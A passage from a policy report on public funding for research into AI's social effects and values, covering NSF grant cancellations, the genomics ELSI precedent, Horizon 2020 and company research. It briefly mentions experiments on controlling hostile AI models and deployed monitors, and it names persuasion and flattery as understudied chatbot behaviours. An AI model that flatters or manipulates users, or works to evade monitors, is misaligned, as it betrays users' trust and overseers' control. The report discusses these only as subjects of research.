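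A reasonable rule would let a government decide in public, through its budget, which subjects to support next. It would not let the government work from an unpublished list, or end a grant that has already passed review because it dislikes the likely findings. By this standard, Britain's decision to take bias out of the institute's remit was legitimate, even if it was a mistake, but using a White House list to terminate grants for research on misinformation was not. Closing SBE would have been legitimate if Congress had voted for it.

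### Would better rules have protected the research?

Arm's-length review would not have been enough to prevent the cancellations, because the grants had already been through NSF's review process. That process protects a proposal until the award but does little afterwards. Britain's Haldane principle has a similar gap, since it covers only the choice of proposals.

An independent board could help if a president could not easily remove it. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) links the National Science Board's weakness in 2026 to a 2012 decision to stop requiring Senate confirmation for its members. Widder, a career-long advocate for NSF, criticises researchers for accepting that change without understanding it. Confirmation would have given senators more of a stake in the board, but would not by itself have stopped a president from dismissing its members.

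Set-asides in law offer more protection, but how much depends on their wording. Democracy Forward (2025), a legal organisation that has often challenged the administration, pointed out in a complaint over the 2025 terminations that several statutes say NSF's director "shall" fund work to bring underrepresented groups into science. NSF had cancelled many grants for such work anyway. The court refused to halt the terminations while the case continued. In March 2026 Judge Jia Cobb allowed claims over about 1,600 grants to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). By then most of the affected researchers had been without their grants for almost a year.

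The 5% limit on cuts to SBE was even weaker. According to the complaint over the closure, Congress put it in the report accompanying the budget, and such reports generally do not bind an agency as a statute does. Juliane Baron of the behavioural sciences federation told McMurray that for decades Congress has legislated only NSF's overall budget and let the agency's scientists decide how to divide it. That custom kept politicians out of scientific decisions only while the agency's leaders wanted that too.

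A better set-aside would be in the text of the law and would name the subject, because NSF could spend a guaranteed budget for SBE entirely on cognitive science. A guaranteed sum for research on AI's effects on society would be harder to divert, though officials could still delay spending it. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF was more than $1 billion behind on its awards with days left in the 2026 financial year. A set-aside therefore also needs a deadline and a public account of the awards.

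Long awards protect research from a change in government only if the funder cannot cancel them at will. Rhea Eskew, a psychologist at Northeastern University, had a three-year SBE grant that ended on 1 July 2026. He told McMurray that he had no suitable call to apply to, so he stopped his experiments and laid off his technician. A six-year grant might have funded his laboratory into the next administration. But under a termination clause like NSF's, a six-year grant is little safer than a three-year one, and it leaves more unspent money for a government looking for savings to cut. The ten-year Dutch programmes on ethics and technology would be equally exposed to cancellation under American terms.

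Research is best protected from a change in one government's priorities when it has several funders that do not all answer to that government. TRAILS, the institute for AI in law and society, has money from both NSF and NIST, but the same president controls both agencies. A programme in computational neuroscience is better protected because its partners include two other US agencies and the governments of Spain, France, Germany, Japan and Israel. SBE, which had been hosting the programme, has no money for it, but the partners could pay for another round. The Alignment Project also spreads the risk, with British, Canadian and Australian backers.

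International money will not replace a national funder, since few foreign governments would pay to study how an American state assesses benefits. Foundations and companies could pay for some of that work, though a company that sells the assessment software has reasons to avoid some questions. For research on a government's own use of AI, a sum written into law and distributed by several independent bodies would be harder to stop than any arrangement the United States had in 2025.

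## Has publicly funded research of this kind changed policy or technology?

Research can take decades to affect a law or a technology, and most programmes on AI's values and effects are less than ten years old. The US government has paid for research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics for much longer, since 1990, and both supporters and critics have examined what that research achieved.

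### A fixed share of the genome budget

In its early years, the US Human Genome Project expected to spend about $3 billion over 15 years to map and sequence human DNA. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, led the work at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At a press conference in October 1988, he announced that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. According to *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996), he was answering a reporter's question, and the announcement surprised both scientists and the members of Congress who funded NIH. Juengst ran NIH's Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) branch from 1990 to 1994.

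The share began at 3% of the NIH genome centre's research grants and soon rose to 5%, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other main funder, set aside 3% of its own genome research money after Senator Al Gore pressed it to. By the end of fiscal 1999, the two agencies had spent about $76 million on ELSI, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The energy department later closed its programme. NIH's genome institute, NHGRI, still has one and set aside $23.5 million for it in fiscal 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

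The 1990 call for proposals listed nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, the privacy of genetic information, and the history of eugenics. It also invited philosophical work on what counts as health or disease, so normative research was eligible from the start.

The law protected the ELSI programme's budget but did not reserve any of it for particular disciplines. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses among the grants and suggested that NIH's standard type of research grant might be the reason. NHGRI's *ELSI Assessment Panel (EAP) Report* (2008) described a wide perception that lawyers and philosophers should look elsewhere for money, and said that NIH's application form might be "quite unsuitable" for their methods.

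### From a grant to a medical guideline

The best-documented case of influence concerns cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. A carrier has one faulty copy of the gene and no symptoms, but two carriers can have a child with the disease. Scientists found the gene in the late 1980s, and a test could soon identify about 70% of carriers. Doctors then had to decide whether to offer the test to everyone. Mass screening for sickle-cell disease had gone badly in the 1970s.

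In 1991 the ELSI programme invited studies of how well people understood their results and how to protect them from distress, stigma and discrimination. It gave about $1 million to clinical research teams, which began work in 1992.

In *Society's Choices*, the science policy consultant Kathi Hanna (1995) thought the studies would come too late to matter. Congress's research office had already concluded in 1992 that carrier screening was entering medical practice and needed little new legislation. By early 1993 the test was cheaper and detected 90% to 95% of carriers, and much of the debate had died down.

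Her verdict was premature, because the results became the basis for a 1997 NIH conference that made recommendations on screening. Professional colleges of obstetricians and geneticists then used those recommendations to write practice guidelines. This account comes from *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* by Boyer and McEwen, who helped direct the programme and so have a reason to praise it. But each step left a public document, so their account is easy to check.

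Hanna credited the studies with a different effect, setting a precedent for measuring a new test's psychological and social effects as well as its safety and accuracy. The National Cancer Institute later did something similar for a genetic marker of cancer risk. The effect is probably real, since both Hanna, a critic of the programme, and Juengst, its former manager, describe it.

### Laws are harder to trace

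The programme influenced employment law mainly through its advisers, the ELSI Working Group. They asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, whether the new Americans with Disabilities Act barred employers from screening applicants' genes. The commission replied that the act did not cover tests showing only a risk of future disease. Juengst describes three years of argument involving ELSI grant holders, a Senate committee and the Justice Department, and by 1995 the commission had changed its position.

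A task force on insurance was less successful. Drawing on grant holders' research, it recommended that insurers not use any information about a person's health, genetic or otherwise, to deny cover. The chair of the working group briefed Hillary Clinton, who was leading the White House's health reform, at an awards dinner. The recommendations went into the administration's health bill, which failed. A 1996 law included a narrower protection, under which a genetic test result without any disease would not count as a pre-existing condition.

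Dolan et al. and Boyer and McEwen also credit ELSI research with preparing the way for the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. This is plausible, since early grants paid for legal analysis of genetic discrimination. But the law passed 18 years after the first grants, and patients' groups and members of Congress were also working on the problem. The research probably contributed, but it's impossible to say how much.

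Policy on gene patents took even longer to change. Congress named patents in the 1993 law that fixed the 5% share, but the programme made little progress on them until it began funding large research centres in 2004. According to Dolan and colleagues, ELSI findings then informed a federal advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence in a case against the company Myriad Genetics. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented, which overturned common practice. The ruling came nine years after funding for the centres began, so a three-year grant would have ended long before it.

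### Changes to the science itself

Some of the clearest effects were on how geneticists worked. In 1995 scientists realised that most of the DNA for the first human genome sequence would come from one person. This didn't greatly concern them, because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI specialists pointed out that if anyone identified the donor, the sequence could expose that person and their relatives to discrimination. Staff at the two agencies then worked with geneticists to recruit more donors and obtain proper consent.

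A longer dispute concerned stored tissue, which researchers had assumed they could use without consent if no names were attached. ELSI grant holders questioned this, and in 1995 a group of them and other specialists recommended that scientists get new consent from donors or obtain a formal waiver. Many researchers objected that this would take time and money, but according to Boyer and McEwen, the recommendations became the basis for many of today's consent procedures. A later ELSI study found that most donors were happy for scientists to reuse their samples but wanted to be asked first.

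ELSI researchers also helped to design the International HapMap Project, which studied genetic differences between populations. They insisted on consulting each community, as well as asking individuals for consent, before collecting samples. The consultations slowed the project and frustrated some geneticists, but helped it avoid the accusations of exploitation that had damaged an earlier project.

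### Critics and defenders

Hanna mainly criticised the programme for having no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. Grant holders mostly wrote for other academics. One listed eight books and articles produced with ELSI money, and Hanna asked whether that was in the public interest. A House committee had made a similar complaint in 1992.

A 1996 review by a joint NIH/DOE committee supported part of this criticism. The committee concluded that the working group's remit was too broad for any single body, and that agencies responsible for mapping genes were not the best place to make national policy on insurance or employment. It favored continuing the research grants but recommended a separate policy committee under the health secretary.

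Other critics doubted that the programme could be independent of the scientists who paid for it. Watson gave them some reason to when he said, "It kept us from being attacked," as quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the working group, recalled him saying more harshly that he had wanted a group that "would talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews resigned in February 1996 after Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned book on behavioural genetics. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but accepted that its autonomy had limits.

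The philosopher Philip Kitcher also objected that the programme paid too much attention to later social consequences and did too little to steer the research itself, according to the summary in *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*.

Juengst replied that the grants were about as free from government influence as public money can be, because outside researchers chose their own subjects and other experts judged the proposals. Several grant holders used that freedom to examine the genome project critically. Stephen Hilgartner, for example, studied how it set its priorities, and Dorothy Nelkin analysed the metaphors scientists used to promote it. One geneticist said it was the only federal science programme he had seen that funded its own critics.

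Juengst argued that the programme did not need a single official channel to influence policy, because it could reach doctors through clinical studies, officials through short reports and politicians through personal contact. The cystic fibrosis and employment cases support his argument, though personal contact is unreliable when it depends on chance, such as who sits next to whom at dinner.

The defence is stronger for the grants than for the working group. Andrews's resignation shows that the head of an agency could overrule advisers who depended on it, but it doesn't show that he interfered with grant holders' research. The changes to consent are also evidence against Kitcher's second objection, because they affected how geneticists collected and used DNA.

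Juengst conceded that the programme could not examine whether the genome project deserved its funding, because its starting assumption was that the project was worthwhile. Two early grant holders, George Annas and Sherman Elias, agreed that the project was the wrong funder for that question. Most funding calls for research on AI have the same limit.

Dolan and colleagues, whose lead author worked at a centre funded by the programme, think it would be a mistake to require ELSI research to show a direct effect on policy. They want funders to decide who is responsible for turning findings into advice, and to train and support researchers if the job is theirs. This seems right, because writing a good book on genetic privacy takes different skills from drafting a law.

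### Where the comparison with AI fails

In *An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025), the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that people governing AI should learn from genetics. According to *Participation at the core* (Nerlich, 2025), she wants the ELSI approach applied to AI, with community engagement at its centre. The HapMap consultations are a good precedent for that engagement.

The money would be easy to find. About 5% of NSF's annual spending on AI would be $35 million, 50% more than the genomics programme receives.

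The programme's influence over the science would be much harder to copy in AI. Public agencies largely ran the genome project, so they could turn a recommendation about consent into a rule for the laboratories they funded. Companies build the most advanced AI models with their own money, and a condition on an NSF grant does not bind them. Genomics had a small version of this problem. After the public project had recruited more donors, a private effort announced a genome based on the DNA of one well-known scientist. This attracted criticism, but the public project's procedures had not prevented it.

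AI also changes faster than genetic testing did. Six years passed between the call for cystic fibrosis studies and the conference that used them. A benefits office that waited six years for a study of its AI adviser would probably have replaced the underlying model several times. Research on a lasting question, such as whether the adviser should mention payments that a claimant has not asked about, would stay useful longer than a measurement of one model's errors.

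The ELSI approach fits best where a government buys or runs the AI, because an agency can write a researcher's recommendation into its contract with a supplier, much as NIH could write one into its grants.

### Responsible research in Horizon 2020

The European Commission made "responsible research and innovation" a priority for every field in Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020. It divided the idea into six themes: ethics, public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, and governance. By 2020 the Commission had put €1.88 billion into more than 1,100 projects related to these themes, out of a total budget of nearly €80 billion.

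Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) examined in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values* whether this priority reached researchers. They first read the Commission's documents for 19 parts of the programme, from broad strategy to individual calls and the criteria for judging proposals. They then interviewed 257 people, including officials and researchers. Finally, they used software to search the stated objectives of all 13,644 available projects for 10 to 12 keywords on each theme.

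The researchers found that the idea was present in general policy statements, less common in calls for proposals and largely absent from the criteria for judging them, so applicants had little reason to take it seriously. Many people who used the term did not understand it as the Commission did, and the researchers concluded that it had often become an "empty signifier". In an earlier survey of more than 3,100 grant holders, the vast majority were not familiar with the concept.

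The keyword search is the weakest part of the study, because a robotics team might consult disabled users carefully without mentioning it in a short list of objectives, or add the word "ethics" and do nothing. The study also took place before the programme had ended, and it could not show what caused the pattern. But the documents and interviews support the same conclusion as the keywords, and the finding that criteria were missing does not rely on the keyword search.

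The study was part of NewHoRRIzon, a project that Horizon 2020 funded, so the Commission paid for an unflattering assessment of its own policy. NewHoRRIzon's *Lacking integration of societal needs and ethical concerns* (2019) argues that the failure severely limits Europe's ability to tackle major social problems. That conclusion goes further than the project's evidence, because the researchers measured what people wrote and knew about responsible research, not whether projects that neglected it solved fewer problems.

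For such a large sum, the policy had little visible effect on what most projects set out to do, although some of the €1.88 billion will have paid for useful work and the researchers call the progress "nontrivial". In genomics, the ELSI programme paid specialists to do a defined job, whereas the Commission asked everyone to be responsible and seldom checked whether they were. Novitzky and colleagues recommend putting the requirement into funding calls and selection criteria, which would cost almost nothing.

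### How often do governments cite the research?

Citations offer a quicker way to look for influence. At a one-day event in 2026, Angel Luis Jaso-Tamame, an engineer at Overton, a company that indexes policy documents, used them to compare NSF's eight directorates. He listed the grants each directorate made in fiscal years 2020 to 2025, matched them to about 127,000 published papers, and searched US government documents for citations to those papers.

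SBE, the NSF's social science directorate, had the largest share of its papers cited in government documents. According to Social Science Space's *NSF's Embattled SBE Directorate Shown as Agency's Policy Heavyweight* (2026), these documents cited 244 of its 4,576 papers, or about 5%, compared with 81 of more than 40,000 papers from mathematics and the physical sciences, or about 0.2%. The computer science directorate had slightly more cited papers, at 267, but SBE's papers were cited in 687 documents, more than any other directorate's.

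For its size, SBE had 4.7 times the policy presence of the next directorate, geosciences. Economists citing one another might explain this result, since the Federal Reserve and the National Bureau of Economic Research both publish many working papers. When Jaso-Tamame removed the bureau's documents to check, SBE still had 2.7 times the policy presence of geosciences.

He called the exercise an initial investigation. It covered only federal documents and missed papers whose authors had not recorded their grant number, an omission that is more common in some fields than others. Overton's data on references is also uneven, a possible limitation that *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examines. Social Science Space has an interest in the result, since it writes for social scientists and promotes a policy-tracking tool that runs on Overton's data.

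Even a perfect count of citations would show only that the author of a document had noticed a paper. An official may cite a study to reject it, or add it to a footnote after making a decision. Influence can also occur without a citation, as when the chair of the ELSI Working Group briefed Hillary Clinton over dinner.

The figures contain little information about AI in particular. Labour economics accounts for 13% of SBE's citations, which suggests that officials would read good research on AI and jobs, but the published summary has no separate figure for that research. AI is the leading topic among the computer science directorate's cited papers, though some of those papers may be about how AI affects people and others only about how to build it.

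### Evidence of use in AI

The most specific example of a grant on AI influencing rules is Karen Yeung's work on European technical standards. Responsible AI UK, which funded the work, says her team secured provisions on fundamental rights in the draft standards. Anyone will be able to check whether those provisions survive in the final versions.

The UK AI Security Institute's early experiments on controlling hostile models may also have influenced the monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic later deployed. The timing is consistent with this, but both companies have their own safety researchers and would have had reasons to build monitors anyway. The account also comes from Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, and would be more convincing if it came from an engineer at either company who credited the experiments with changing a design.

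Totals that funders report themselves, such as Responsible AI UK's count of influences on policy, are weaker evidence than either case. The AI Security Institute's study of political persuasion is excellent research, but it will change policy only when a regulator acts on it.

NSF's Fairness in AI programme is harder to judge. If nobody reports on its projects as a group, as Brookings feared, an outsider can't tell whether the research had no influence or nobody recorded it. NSF could still find out by asking the grant holders, and the courts, agencies and companies they hoped to help, which results anyone has used.

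## Does public money fill the gap that companies leave?

Companies publish some of the most influential research on AI, and several studies have measured how much of it concerns ethics, law or society. The studies found that companies neglect certain subjects, some of which universities neglect too.

### What companies publish

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of company research on responsible AI, but it stops at 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. It covers 519 companies that held an AI patent and had published AI research. Between 2010 and 2022, 34.5% of them published at least one peer-reviewed paper on responsible AI. The researchers identified these papers with software trained mainly on the proceedings of three specialist conferences. The software was right in 92.4% of the 500 cases they checked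 by hand.

Leading companies published about as much AI research as leading universities, but a smaller proportion of it was on responsible AI, according to a comparison of 100 of each. A few large companies did this work well, but most of the others did none. IBM, Google and Microsoft had rates close to those of elite universities, and company researchers helped to write half of the 50 most-cited papers from specialist conferences on responsible AI.

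Companies and universities also chose different subjects. In 391 papers written only by company researchers, the common themes were technical, such as making a model's decisions explainable. The 10,408 papers written only by university researchers gave more attention to ethics, accountability and effects on society. Human rights and the environment came up less often in company papers. Companies have a commercial reason to favor technical subjects. A benefits office is more likely to buy an AI adviser that can explain its answers, but it will seldom pay extra for one whose vendor has studied claimants' rights.

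Ahmed and colleagues searched US patents to see whether anyone used the research. Between 2010 and 2022, patents cited 396 university papers on responsible AI and 15,236 on conventional AI. These counts exaggerate the neglect, partly because there were far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. Patent citations also miss other uses of the research, such as when a company changes a policy after reading an ethics paper or gives away a tool, as IBM did with a toolkit of more than 70 measures of fairness.

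Later studies cover the period when companies were selling chatbots. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney (2024) found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse between January 2022 and July 2024. His count would exclude a study of how an adviser treats claimants.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* used a broader definition of safety that includes technical alignment and testing. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Companies do a lot of technical alignment and testing, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that they do proportionately less safety research. Research on ethics and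 bias came mainly from universities.

The same study searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These subjects appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Those figures overstate the amount of safety research, since only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers dealt with safety. Only 22 papers concerned behaviour such as persuasion or flattering the user, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to a chatbot.

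The figure for universities is more worrying than the one for companies, because universities receive public money and do not sell chatbots, yet they were only slightly more likely to study these subjects. Six elite American universities can't represent academic research everywhere, but they are among the places best able to do this work.

The field has grown since then, but its range of subjects has not widened much. According to *Brainrot* (2026), leading AI conferences published more than 2,000 papers on AI safety in 2025, about 12% of the total, compared with about 600, or 9%, in 2022. The main subjects were "information hazards", such as leaks of private data, and discrimination and hate speech. *Brainrot* argues that researchers have overlooked addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities they stop using because AI does the work. Information hazards also dominated safety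 research at FAccT, a conference where critics of AI are welcome.

Conferences devoted to ethics and society remain small. *Whose Safety?* (2026) collected 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and only 1,708 of them (2.5%) came from ethics and society conferences. The larger conferences also publish some ethics papers, so the subject's true share is probably higher.

Counting papers also misses work that companies don't publish. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies based on interviews, surveys and other contact with people working in industry. They found that these workers often had limited training and uneven support from their employers, and that few of the available tools suited their daily work. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which has no obvious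 reason to exaggerate these problems.

### What companies do about values

Companies do their most important work on values when they write rules for their models. Anthropic says its constitution, published in January 2026, "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Its two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, both trained as philosophers. OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024.

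A search for ethical vocabulary can miss this work. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that only 7 of 52 research articles OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in their text. This is some evidence of how the company presents itself, but a rule about when a model may refuse a request is an ethical rule even if it isn't labeled as one.

OpenAI has also sought the public's views. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might disagree about the right answer. They ranked four possible replies to each request, explained their choices, and scored and wrote criteria for a good reply. The researchers then had an AI model rank the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec and compared the two rankings.

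People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff and software turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside as impractical or contrary to its principles.

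The 80% figure is weaker support for the rules than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the model that did the ranking had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. Participants had to be able to read English, and the researchers did not ask them afterward whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. OpenAI also acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. Still, few companies have published this much about how they consulted the public and what they did with the answers.

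Companies also study AI's effects. In 2026 Anthropic combined three research teams into the Anthropic Institute, whose subjects include jobs and the legal system. It has about 30 staff, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The staff can use information that only the builders of advanced models have, and Anthropic promises that they will report their findings candidly.

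Companies may not publish findings that are bad for business. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI became "more guarded" about publishing negative economic findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees left over it. This is a second-hand account of an allegation, but a company can hold back such research without breaking any rule, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

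Most of this work does not address whether a company should be deciding at all. OpenAI begins the report on its experiment by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Participants' rankings, explanations and criteria informed the proposed changes, but OpenAI chose the requests and kept the final decision for itself. Anthropic assumes that companies will decide when it lists, among the questions that led to its institute, how society will "help companies determine" the right values for AI. Lawfare, a legal affairs website, raises the more open question of which outsiders may help shape Anthropic's constitution.

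The people consulted also judged replies as users might. A claimant whose payment depends on an AI adviser may never see the adviser's conversation with the office, so she would have no replies to rank. She might reasonably want a say in whether the office uses an adviser at all, but companies that sell advisers have little reason to ask her.

### The five tests

Companies therefore leave a gap by studying AI's effects selectively and largely avoiding the question of their own authority. The table shows how public funding does on the five tests.

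| Test | Verdict | Decisive fact |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Too little for research on values | UKRI's two responsible AI programmes average about 2.4% of its planned AI spending, and values are only part of their work |
| Subject | Good on some effects, poor on values | Of 41 awards sorted by question, six were normative, and five of those came from one ARIA call |
| Duration | Unreliable | NSF had cancelled 1,752 grants by 21 May 2025 |
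| Access to AI systems | Poor | Even Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models |
| Independence | Better than company research, but incomplete | OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for the Alignment Project's first round |

Public funders have sometimes supported research on subjects that companies neglected. The AI Security Institute's experiments studied persuasion, one of the behaviours on which the five companies and six universities had published little. British research on uncertain AI evidence in criminal trials is another example, since a vendor of facial recognition software has little reason to fund mock trials that could show its product confuses jurors.

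How long funding lasts depends heavily on the country. Researchers in the Dutch ten-year programmes could follow a slow effect such as deskilling from its beginnings, while those on a one-year Canadian grant could only take a first measurement. The American cancellations show that funding can also end before a grant's stated term.

Access to companies' models and data is the hardest gap to fill with money alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the models tested in academic papers with the best models at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The median paper was about 10 points behind. That is roughly ten months of progress, since the best models were improving by about 12.5 points a year, and the gap was widening by about four points a year. Lack of access is only one possible cause, because academic studies also take a long time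 to run and publish. A grant can pay for the newest model on sale, but not for things a company won't sell, such as records of how people use its models.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* proposes a tiered system for those records. Approved academics would receive limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would get some legal protection in return for disclosure. Setting up this system would depend more on legislation than on research funding.

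Independent researchers also work under stricter rules. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), journals routinely publish industry studies without the ethics approval they require from universities. Companies can therefore run experiments on their users that outside scientists could not ethically repeat.

Public programmes give researchers more independence than companies do, because a grant holder can usually publish without asking a company's permission. But academics often have company money as well. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* notes that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, while a search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. This is a rough comparison between people and papers, but it suggests that many recipients do not disclose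 the money.

Company money can also bias a field even when no one interferes with the results. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes how a company can support scientists whose subjects and methods tend to produce findings it likes. A public programme that takes company money can be biased in the same way if the company helps choose the subject, as Amazon did for Fairness in AI.

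### Does public money add research or replace it?

A programme could pass all five tests and still add nothing, if the same research would have happened anyway. Suppose a government gives a university £1 million to study the benefits adviser. If nobody else would have paid, total spending on research rises by £1 million. If a foundation was about to give the team the same amount and now spends it on something unrelated, the total doesn't rise. Economists call this "crowding out". The total could also rise by more than £1 million if the results lead a company to start its own research, which economists call "crowding in".

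Economists have mostly studied this question in medicine, defence and energy. They can't simply compare people who won grants with people who didn't, because funders choose strong applicants who would probably have done well without the money. The better studies use cases where chance or politics decided who was funded.

Two studies found crowding in, where public funding leads companies to do more research of their own. Azoulay and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used quirks in the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that gave some fields more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in military research budgets, which depend more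 on politics than on an industry's prospects. When government funding for research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own spending on research rose by 5% to 6%.

Studies of grants to small companies have reached conflicting results. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that US grants to small firms replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared energy firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one, and found that an early grant raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from about 10% to 19%.

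Winning a public grant can have little effect on how much an academic publishes. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared scientists just above and just below the cut-off for NIH grants. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over five years, an increase of 7%, probably because scientists who narrowly lost found money elsewhere.

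The source of the money can change the research even when the total does not fall. Babina and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, followed researchers at 22 American universities after sudden federal cuts in their narrow fields. The researchers published less and started fewer technology companies, but they patented more, and private firms more often owned the patents.

These findings apply only partly to research on what AI should value. When public science crowds in private investment, it usually does so by making a product easier to develop, so a company invests in the next step. An argument that claimants should have a veto over some uses of AI doesn't lead to a product and might prevent one. Patent counts would show no effect even if the argument changed the law.

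The result for academics is more relevant, but public grants could make either more or less difference in research on AI values. A philosopher of AI has fewer other funders to try than a biologist who loses an NIH grant, so a public grant should matter more to the philosopher. But a philosopher with a permanent post may write the same essay without a grant. Public money probably adds most where research needs a team, such as the 31 researchers in the PHAWM project who built auditing tools for the public.

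Responsible AI research itself shows slight evidence of crowding in. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies tend to publish on certain topics after academics have introduced them. This is the order one would expect if public research gave companies ideas, but it is not proof, because both groups could be reacting to the same scandal.

Funders could learn more at little cost by following up with the teams they reject. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 teams and funded 60. The other 41 had worked with an expert on a serious proposal and received nothing. In two years, the AI Security Institute could ask those 41 teams what they had done instead and compare them with the winners that had scored only slightly higher. This would give it a fair estimate of what its money added. The same method would work for the 62 applications that reached the final stage of its Systemic AI Safety grants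 and lost.

### The philanthropists' billion

Foundations now fund technical alignment on a scale that few public programmes come close to. Geoffrey Irving started the non-profit Resolution after leaving the AI Security Institute. In July 2026 Resolution reported a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

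Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The AI Security Institute's first Alignment Project round was £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. The full grant is more than four times that amount, and the guaranteed part is about three times. The grant went to one organisation, while the Institute's round funded 60 projects.

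The grant also came quickly, with confirmation six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. NSF says it spends just over $700 million a year on AI of every kind. The comparison somewhat overstates Coefficient Giving's annual spending, because some of its commitments cover several years.

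A foundation is now looking for technical alignment projects to support, which weakens the case for public spending on that work, at least as a way to fill a gap. A good alignment team that fails to win a government grant has a better chance of finding money elsewhere than it had in 2024, so each public grant probably adds less. Governments can still provide things a foundation can't easily supply, such as classified information or a link to regulators.

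Much less of this money goes to values and social effects. The largest recent grants that Coefficient Giving describes include more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is adding work on economics. Other foundations interested in AI and society have smaller budgets for it. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) plans to give $100 million over five years, split among AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

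Philanthropy also has a problem with independence. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and a typical grant at the foundation needs approval from just one person besides the main investigator. This lets the foundation move fast, but it is a poor way to decide whose values a public service should follow, because the people affected can't vote the funder out.

### The case that public money fills the gap

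Defenders of public funding can point to good research that companies had little reason to commission, such as the ten-year Dutch programme on the ethics of technology and ARIA's work on combining people's views of acceptable risk. Because anyone can use the results for free, a few projects might serve everyone, and a share of 1% or 2% may be enough.

The best reply to this defence is that normative research improves through criticism, which requires competing teams. When one team proposes how much blocking power a minority should have, another needs to look for cases where the proposal fails, and a third might argue that voting is the wrong approach. If only one project is funded, nobody else has time to challenge its answer. ARIA's rules for combining views also still need to be tested with the people who would live under them. Governments can support the kind of research the defence describes,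 but they have funded less of it than the defence implies.

### The case that it does not

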